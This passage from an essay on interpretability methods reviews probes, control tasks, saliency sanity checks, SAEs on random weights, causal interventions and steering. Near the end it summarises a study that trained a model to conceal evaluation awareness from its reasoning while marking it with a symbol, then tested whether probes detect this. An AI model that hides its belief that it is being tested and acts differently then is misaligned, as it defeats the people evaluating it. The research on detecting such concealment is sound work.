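Donoway and colleagues expect a model to need very little of this information for a skill it already has, because the examples only have to indicate which skill to apply. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might sensibly answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show which kind of answer is wanted. They also argue that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty. That is possible when the label is text, but a yes-or-no label can't remove more than one bit on average.

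Experiments seem to support this view. In *Bits That Count*, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance, whereas teaching it something new took orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

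These results would be circular if the only sign that a model already had a skill were that it learned the skill quickly. Donoway and colleagues avoid this by first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, and then measuring how much information it needs to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that fast learning indicates prior knowledge, at least for skills and when we know how fast the same model learns without that knowledge. Few-shot tests of features usually lack this comparison.

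### Stronger than decodable, weaker than used

These measures support the second of the three claims in the first section, that the representation makes the label easy to learn. This claim is stronger than the claim that the label is decodable. Whitney and colleagues point out that an encrypted message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plan, even if nobody can break the code.

How easily a label is learned depends on the readout, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge, but this may not be too serious in practice. Voita and Titov repeated one comparison of real and arbitrary labels with ten probe designs. Code length gave the right result with all ten, while accuracy gave the wrong result with eight. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* computes code length with a mixture of simple and complex readouts, switching between them as labels come in. Inductive-bias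 probes examine the network instead of the readout, by testing what rule the network itself tends to extrapolate from a small dataset.

A probe may succeed with few labels even if the model had learned only the features that make up a concept, and not the concept itself. ResNet50 was never trained on a picture labelled "coati" and has no output for one, yet five pictures were enough for a probe to tell coatis from numbats. The model had presumably learned to represent fur, snouts and stripes, in which the two animals differ, and the probe combined these features. A researcher who finds a "harmful request" direction from eight prompts may likewise have combined features for violent words and an urgent tone.

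Fast learning is even weaker evidence that the network uses the distinction. Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure does not capture meaning, since it shows that predictions improved but not how. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 12 linguistic properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. They measured how well a linear probe could read each property and how sensitive the model's next-word loss was to changes along the directions the probe read. Probe scores mostly rose throughout training. For several properties, including part of speech, the sensitivity peaked early and then declined, although it stayed above the level for arbitrary labels. Sensitivity to small changes is not quite the same as use, but if a better probe score meant heavier use, we would expect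 sensitivity to rise along with probe scores, and for these properties it didn't.

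## The view that the readout can produce the success

Because a probe is itself trained, sceptics worry that a capable enough one can learn the task from the labels and use the activations only to tell inputs apart. Its score would then be evidence about the probe rather than the network. A related worry is that the answer was already easy to read from the input, so the network's processing contributed nothing to the probe's success.

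### Teaching a probe nonsense

Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the standard statement of the worry about probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*: if a representation preserves everything in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To see how much a probe can do by itself, they gave it a task that no language model could have learned.

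The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using ELMo's activations. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that were missing from its training data. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

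| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on nonsense tags. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored slightly higher on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

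High control accuracy, meaning high accuracy on random tags, shows that a probe could have reached a good score on real tags by memorising them, but not that it did. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This result raised doubts about whether control accuracy measures only the probe. If it did, a probe should learn random tags equally well from any representation.

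Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest that the representation matters. The same linear probe learned 71% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65% from its second layer, and 76% from an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. Words are apparently easier to recognise in the untrained network.

This helps to explain why, on real tags, the probe scored almost as well on the untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). The probe on the second layer had less access to the identity of each word, so Hewitt and Liang infer that, despite the similar scores, it must have relied more on something ELMo had learned. They also report an earlier finding by Zhang and Bowman (2018) that trained and untrained networks score almost equally when the probe gets plenty of labels, but that trained ones score clearly higher when it gets fewer.

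### What changes with twenty labels

An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe on it can almost always fit any labelling of 20 examples. The probe's accuracy on those examples is therefore uninformative.

A probe can much less easily reach high accuracy on held-out examples by memorising. Twenty labelled examples contain at most 20 distinct words. If these make up 10% of the words in the test set, a probe that only memorised them would get that 10% right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a total of 55%. A probe that scores 90% must have found some regularity that extends to words it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang observed a milder version of this effect when they cut the training data from about 40,000 sentences to 400. Their part-of-speech probes became more selective, but much less accurate on the grammatical task.

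A few-shot test mostly removes the worry about memorisation, but the regularity may still come from the input rather than from anything the network learned. In the earlier example, a list of suspicious words did nearly as well as the probe.

The readout can also suit the task for reasons largely unrelated to its capacity. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, classified a text as toxic if a single feature fired. This is sensible because one insult can make a long text toxic, but the researchers supplied that fact when they chose how to combine the tokens, and a simple keyword filter uses it too. Similarly, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours rules that use few features, which helps if the label depends on only a few words.

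Selectivity can't detect this kind of help. A well-chosen way of combining tokens raises the score on the real task but not on random labels, so the probe looks more selective. The obvious remedy is to give a rival representation the same readout.

### The information was in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more radical objection, which would apply even to a perfect probe. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations that a network computes from it, and $T$ the label. The *mutual information* between the label and the activations is

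$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, and processing can lose information about the label but never add any. This gives $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, then we could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so nothing is lost either:

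$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. An untrained network would usually pass the same test, since random weights rarely map two sentences to the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in a network's activations makes no sense by this measure, because we already know the answer.

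They also reject the distinction between a probe that reads the representation and one that learns the task, calling it a "false dichotomy". A probe's average loss gives a lower bound on $I(T;R)$, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is a normal part of knowing a language. They note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights.

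Instead of using control tasks, they compared the activations with a version deliberately stripped of some information. The activations came from BERT, a language model whose activations reflect a word's context, and the stripped version was fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They called the difference in information about the label the *gain*. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, where context should matter more, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12% of the total uncertainty.

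The estimated gain for parts of speech in Turkish was −0.13 bits. This can't be the true value, since one can recover the word, and hence its fastText vector, from BERT's activations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) sets out where such errors come from:

$$\text{true gain} - \text{estimated gain} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\Vert\, q_c).$$

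The first term on the right is the extra loss, in bits, of the BERT probe compared with a perfect probe, and the second is the same for the fastText probe. So even with about 38,000 labelled words to learn from, the BERT probe's extra loss must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. With 20 labels, both probes would be far from perfect, and comparing them would mostly measure how easy each representation is to learn from.

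But a few-shot test measures ease of learning. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They found ease of extraction hard to define, but recommend that the field pursue it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later defined information in terms of what an observer believes after seeing a limited amount of data. Under this definition, processing can increase information. Someone with 20 labelled prompts may learn far more from a network's activations than from the text, even though the text contains everything the activations do.

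The information argument therefore shows that we learn almost nothing about a network from the fact that a label can be decoded from it. The network may still make the label easy to learn, but testing this requires comparing the readout's performance on the network with its performance on the raw input and on an untrained network.

### Saliency maps from networks that know nothing

The simplest saliency map marks each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much an image classifier's score would change if the pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient backwards through the network and discards negative values along the way, which produces cleaner pictures.

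In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones, block by block, from the output back to the input. They recomputed the maps after each replacement.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the learned weights, the plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, even when no learned weights were left. Two other methods gave mixed results on an image of a junco, a small bird. After several blocks had been randomised, the bird was still recognisable in their maps, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class was no longer related to the original map.

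They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks got over 95% of their training examples right by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit.

The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simple network that slides one 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby results were positive. In a uniform region, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the network has learned nothing.

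If someone had scored these maps by how well they covered the bird, guided backpropagation might have done well, but because of the photograph and the network's architecture. Later work, however, found that the test itself is easy to misread.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images usually contained one centred object. The right map for a trained network highlights that object, and the map for a random network may highlight it too because the image contains no other object. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. So the method does depend on what the network has learned, but the original images could not show this.

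Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because it looks different each time. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they covered up the regions each map marked as important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the classifier's output better than several methods that passed the test.

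I think the objections limit the test but don't undo its main result. A picture that looks right is not evidence of learning if an untrained network produces the same picture. But an untrained network is an informative control only on tasks it should fail. For this reason, finding the only object in a photograph is a poor few-shot test, and using photographs with several objects is better.

### Interpretable latents from random weights

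*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained word embeddings.

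They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with a common automated procedure. A language model read texts on which the latent fired and wrote an explanation, such as "words related to economic development". Next, the model received texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent had fired on them. The latent counts as interpretable if these judgments are accurate.

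Trained and random networks often had similar scores, especially among the larger models. Standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were similar too. Scores fell to about chance only in a harsher control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which made repeated words impossible to recognise.

Two examples show how a random network can produce an interpretable latent. One latent from an untrained network fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. Another, from a network with random weights, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. These latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning, so they are easy to explain and can easily get high interpretability scores.

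Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents fired on many different words but still fitted a single explanation. In random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Heap and colleagues propose an explanation based on the structure of language. If word embeddings are already sums of a few directions from a long list, we can write an embedding as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves $z$ as it was, so an SAE can still recover it. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

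They show that the scores don't establish whether a latent reflects learning, but they do not claim that SAEs on trained networks find nothing real. A few-shot test could easily have the same weakness, since a latent for "she" from a random network would presumably have helped SHIFT tell professors from nurses. A researcher who wants to claim that a latent reflects learning should run the same few-shot test on SAEs from a random network. Korznikov and colleagues use a related control that keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE.

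### Controls in recent probe studies

Probe studies from 2026 often include such controls, but some of these controls test much less than they seem to. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in seven language models. To avoid giving away the label, they had a language model write pairs of sentences with the same structure, with the concept present in only one.

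One of their controls trains the probe on random labels and scores it on the real ones. Random labels have no connection to the real ones, so accuracy should fall to about 50% for any probe on any activations, even if the original probe had only learned to spot the word "aim". They reason that a drop in accuracy would show that the original probe relied on a meaningful connection between activations and labels, but the control can't distinguish a concept from a superficial cue. It can still expose a mistake in the experiment. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because it scores the probe on the same arbitrary rule it was trained on.

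Two of their other checks are more informative. They compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 weights, and it still worked well, so its success did not depend on having thousands of weights. A probe on the embedding of the sentence's last token did no better than chance, which shows that the last token alone didn't reveal the label, though the other words might have. A probe on the average of all the embeddings would be a stronger test, because that average is close to a list of the words in the sentence.

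Shuffling labels is a more useful control when it leaves a suspected cue in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must have detected more than position.

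*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is even. Its control probes are trained on labels shuffled between inputs as whole sequences, which preserves whatever position alone can predict. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 24%, the same as predicting from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

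Some studies give a different argument for crediting the network. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight clusters without labels. Videos of different actions fell into the clusters in different proportions. Liu argues that this structure must come entirely from the model's training, because the model's weights stayed fixed and the clustering method used no information about actions.

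That rules out the labels as the source, but not the videos. Different actions involve different objects, backgrounds and movements, and a video model with fixed random weights would probably preserve some of these differences. Liu's comparison with random noise can't rule this out, because noise has no such differences. The reported effects were also small, at most 0.12 bits out of a possible 3, so a simple visual cue could explain them.

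### What each control can rule out

The table applies when the probe clearly beats the control on held-out data and both use the same readout and the same number of labels.

| Control | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the success |
|---|---|---|
| A random label for each word | The probe memorised a label for each word | A cue in the input, or a readout that happens to suit the task |
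| Labels shuffled at random | Chance, and some mistakes in the experiment | Any real regularity, however superficial |
| Labels shuffled within each position | Position alone gave the answer | Any other cue |
| Raw input | The label was just as easy to learn without the network | The network's architecture, even without training |
| Untrained network | The input and the architecture were enough | A learned cue that merely accompanies the concept |

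For a few-shot test, the last two rows matter most, because 20 labels already leave little room for memorisation. A probe that beats both controls is good evidence that training made the label easier to learn. But none of the five controls intervenes on the network's computation, so a probe could pass all of them by reading something the network never uses.

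## The view that a concept must be shown to be used

On the causal view, a network has a concept only if it uses that concept in its computation. To show that it does, researchers have to change the supposed concept inside the network and see how the output changes.

This view grew out of disappointment with probes. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in networks' activations, such as parts of speech and sentence length. Two studies from 2020 showed why many researchers were wrong to treat these findings as a guide to what the networks relied on.

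### Information that a network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which verb tense was useless, then probed them for tense. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000, so tense never varied and couldn't help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

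A probe had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.9% of the time when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular gave similar results.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two training sets. Networks can also pick up useless information by themselves. In an artificial task with strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

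These experiments show that a network can encode a property it doesn't need. They don't establish whether the networks trained on mixed tenses used tense, since the probe scored the same either way.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for use directly, by removing a property from BERT's activations and watching what happened to its predictions. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property from an activation $h$. If the classifier reads along a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal step is

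$$h' = h - (w^{\top}h)\,w ,$$

which sets the activation's position along $w$ to zero. Another classifier may still find the property in $h'$, so they trained a new one, removed what it used, and repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the result to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

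| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
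| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (always giving the same answer scores 59%), yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations reduced accuracy even further, but it meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, which leaves very little whichever directions are chosen. The comparison with random directions shows that at most a small part of that drop was specific to grammar.

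Removing the property might also remove other information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the true labels and retrained it. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but not for grammatical relations.

The finding about phrases also depends on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it hardly needed grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A removal experiment can therefore show that a network doesn't need a piece of information at one layer for one task, which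 is much weaker than showing that the network never uses it.

### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

Removing a concept should make a network worse at something, but so would many kinds of damage. A swap tests a more specific prediction, because the network should give a particular new answer and leave its other answers alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark on this idea, with 3,552 cities and four other types of entity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted it as one of eight tests for SAEs. To test whether some latents represent the country a city is in, a researcher would do the following:

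1. Run the language model on "Tokyo is a large city" and use the SAE to turn the activation at "Tokyo" into a list of latent strengths.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and do the same at "Paris".
3. In the list for Paris, replace the strengths of the supposed country latents with those from Tokyo.
4. Turn the edited list back into an activation, put it in place of the original, and let the model finish the sentence. It should now answer "Japan".
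5. Make the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French".

The score has two parts. *Cause* is the share of swaps in which the target attribute changes to Tokyo's value, and *isolation* is the share in which another attribute keeps Paris's value, averaged over the other attributes:

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}\big).$$

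An intervention can easily do well on one part of the score and badly on the other. Replacing the whole activation changes the country but usually changes everything else too, and it scored 40.5% when Huang and colleagues tested it on held-out entities in Llama 2 7B. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would have perfect isolation but no effect on the target.

Some of the results look poor against these reference points. The SAE scored 48.6% and a direction-finding method based on linear probes scored 48.8%, so neither did better than leaving the model alone. The best method scored 60.1%, but it was trained directly on the correct answers to swaps, for both parts of the score. The SAE was an early one with 16,384 latents. Among the more than 200 SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, a newer design called Matryoshka did best on RAVEL, although it was slightly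 worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

A low isolation score doesn't always mean that the method has failed. Country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate, even for the best method, while language and continent were separable. The model may well infer the language partly from the country, in which case changing the country should change the language. So the Paris example, which requires changing the country but not the language, may depend on a separation that the model doesn't make.

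A high RAVEL score also does not guarantee that the SAE learned anything, since SAEs with partly random dictionaries can pass the test, as a later section describes.

Some tests edit activations without testing whether the model uses the concept. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a swap can succeed by changing a few important latents even if the concept is spread over many more. They therefore add two tests, one based on SHIFT, that set latents to zero and check whether the concept disappears completely. But they measure the effect on a separately trained probe and never run the rest of the language model. These tests can show that a few latents contain everything the probe needs, but not that the model uses them.

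### Reading and steering can come apart

On this view, a few-shot readout would still be valuable if directions that classify well were also good for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that surveys of interpretability often fail to distinguish clearly between diagnosing a model and intervening on it. Recent results suggest that the difference is large.

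Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared ways of finding a direction for a colour in three models that answer questions about images. One was to train a probe to detect the colour. Another was to average the activations for images containing it and subtract the overall average. To make a model report a red flower as blue, they took the part of each activation $h$ that lay along the red direction and moved it to the blue one:

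$$h' = h - (h^{\top} v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{red}} + (h^{\top} v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{blue}} .$$

They found the directions using artificial images of coloured shapes and tested them on 60 real photographs, making 300 colour changes. The table shows how often the model named the new colour after a change.

| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
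| Trained probe, restricted to the main dimensions of variation among the probes | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

For combinations such as "blue triangle", the plain probes succeeded at most 2% of the time. The class averages reached 78.1% on Qwen and 75.3% on Gemma, but only 35.9% on InternVL, where the restricted probes reached 46.8%.

Savietto and colleagues think the probes learned shortcuts. A probe can classify perfectly and still steer badly. Suppose, for example, that the first entry of an activation is the amount of red plus the brightness of the image, and the second entry is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly the amount of red, so an ideal probe has weights of 1 and −1. But adding red to an image changes only the first entry. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second entry, as if the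 image had become darker. If red and brightness are unrelated, the class averages differ only in the first entry, so steering along their difference would change only the entry that red affects.

The comparison was not quite even, because the probes came from images with several objects and the averages from images with one. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for few-shot tests. A successful probe gives little reason to expect that its direction will steer the model. If steering along that direction fails, the model may still use the concept, because the probe may have found the wrong direction for changing it.

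### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. Given the number $x$, the network sets its three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is not connected to the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

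Suppose we want the network to answer 7 when its input is 3. The straightforward way is to change the third unit from 3 to 7. But we could also swap along the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. The hidden units are $(3, 0, 3)$ for the input 3 and $(7, 0, 7)$ for the input 7, so this swap adds 2 to each of the first two units:

$$(3, 0, 3) \;\rightarrow\; (5, 2, 3), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 3 = 7 .$$

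The answer is right, although neither unit we changed contributes to the network's normal computation. The first unit differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but never varies. Combining them lets the difference in the first unit activate the second, which creates a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands something to an unnamed person. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". To find where the model stores the order of the two names, they used optimisation to search for a single direction along which a swap would make it prefer "John". They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 0% means no change and 100% means that the model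 no longer preferred either name on average.

| What they swapped | In one block of layer 8 | In the model's main stream of activations after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The single direction found by optimisation | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 14% | 128% |

An earlier analysis had found that the block in the first column contributes little to this task. Swapping the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. A practical test for the illusion is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. Doing so eliminated most of the effect in this block. It would have made little difference if the direction had been genuine, as it did in the residual stream.

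They expect such false directions to be common. The block's activation has 3,072 entries, which a matrix then compresses to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect anything later. The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights that don't seem to store it.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests this analysis. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, because a change of coordinates would turn the false direction into the real one. They reply that in GPT-2, such a change would have to mix activations from different parts of the network. I find this a convincing reason to run their test, but it doesn't provide a general definition of a real direction.

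*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers often train a reversible map that transforms each activation so that some entries represent one of the algorithm's variables. They swap those entries between two inputs, map the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's output is what the algorithm would give. The map is usually linear, but the method's definition doesn't require this.

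Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, such a test can be passed for any algorithm that solves the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- each layer can produce every possible output, given suitable activations;
- the network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps;
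- the network solves the task.

The intuition is that each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. The map can then select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm is therefore in the map, and the network only has to supply the inputs and outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the task with the two names and Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. On held-out examples, a flexible map made the models behave exactly as the algorithm predicted, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. In a much smaller network, one algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, which they attributed to the flexible map being too small.

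As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough, and a linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training. An intervention is evidence about the network to the extent that the map is too simple to have solved the task by itself. This issue closely resembles the earlier dispute about probes. But requiring a linear map assumes that the network stores its concepts linearly, and the intervention can't test that assumption.

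### Models whose contents are known

Researchers can also check a readout on a model whose contents they already know. The cleanest case is artificial data with planted features, as in the test described in the first section, where SAEs missed most of the planted directions. All the right answers are known for such data, but no network uses the features to compute anything, so the data can't test use. Models that play board games are more realistic. Karvonen and colleagues mention earlier SAE tests on such models, where researchers know the state of the board at every move but not in what terms the network represents it.

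Researchers can also train a trait into a language model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to test whether readouts can detect when a model treats a prompt as a test of its abilities or behaviour. A model may do so without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is not a reliable guide. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its written reasoning while still producing the symbol, which provides a label for each prompt.

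They built ten linear probes from the original model, without using the symbol as a label, and applied them to the modified model's activations before the symbol appeared. They also tried the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives AUCs on four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began to reason.

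| Readout | WildChat (real users' chats) | BBH (reasoning problems) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten probes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian Lens readout | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Probe direction that steered best | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

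Given one prompt that led to the symbol and one that did not, the best probe typically ranked them correctly about two times in three, and on two of the four sets it did no better than chance. Even these scores are probably too high, since they come from the best of ten probes at the best of 11 positions. The BBH scores mean little because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

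The last row is the reverse of what happened with the vision-language models. Adding this direction to the activations at six layers raised the rate of the symbol on one set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%, but the direction was almost useless for predicting when the symbol would appear. Successful steering therefore doesn't validate a probe either, because a direction can influence a behaviour without being a good detector of it.

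How much this counts against the probes depends on whether the symbol marks the trait. There is good evidence that it responds to the idea of evaluation. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every set. But without such a statement, its appearance depended mostly on whether the prompt looked like an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam and 5% of answers to those harmful requests, although the original model had sometimes written that such requests might be a test. The symbol may therefore miss some of the suspicions that a probe was built to detect.

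The probes also had to work on a model that further training had changed. Probes trained on the modified model, with the symbol as the label, might have scored much higher, but they could have learned to recognise exam questions. Four of the ten probes, much like the readout in the chatbot example, used the difference between average activations for contrasting prompts, such as those mentioning a real user and those mentioning an evaluator. These four had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so directions built from explicit statements about evaluation were poor predictors of when the model would treat an ordinary prompt as a test.

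## How labels and chance can supply the answer

A good score can overstate the quality of the features. One cause is *label leakage*, which is success that comes from information the labels supplied while the researcher was choosing features, adjusting settings or collecting examples, and not from the features themselves. Luck can also inflate the score when labels are few. The two tend to occur together, since a researcher who uses ten labels to search through thousands of latents has thousands of chances to find one that fits those labels by luck.

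### Searching a large dictionary

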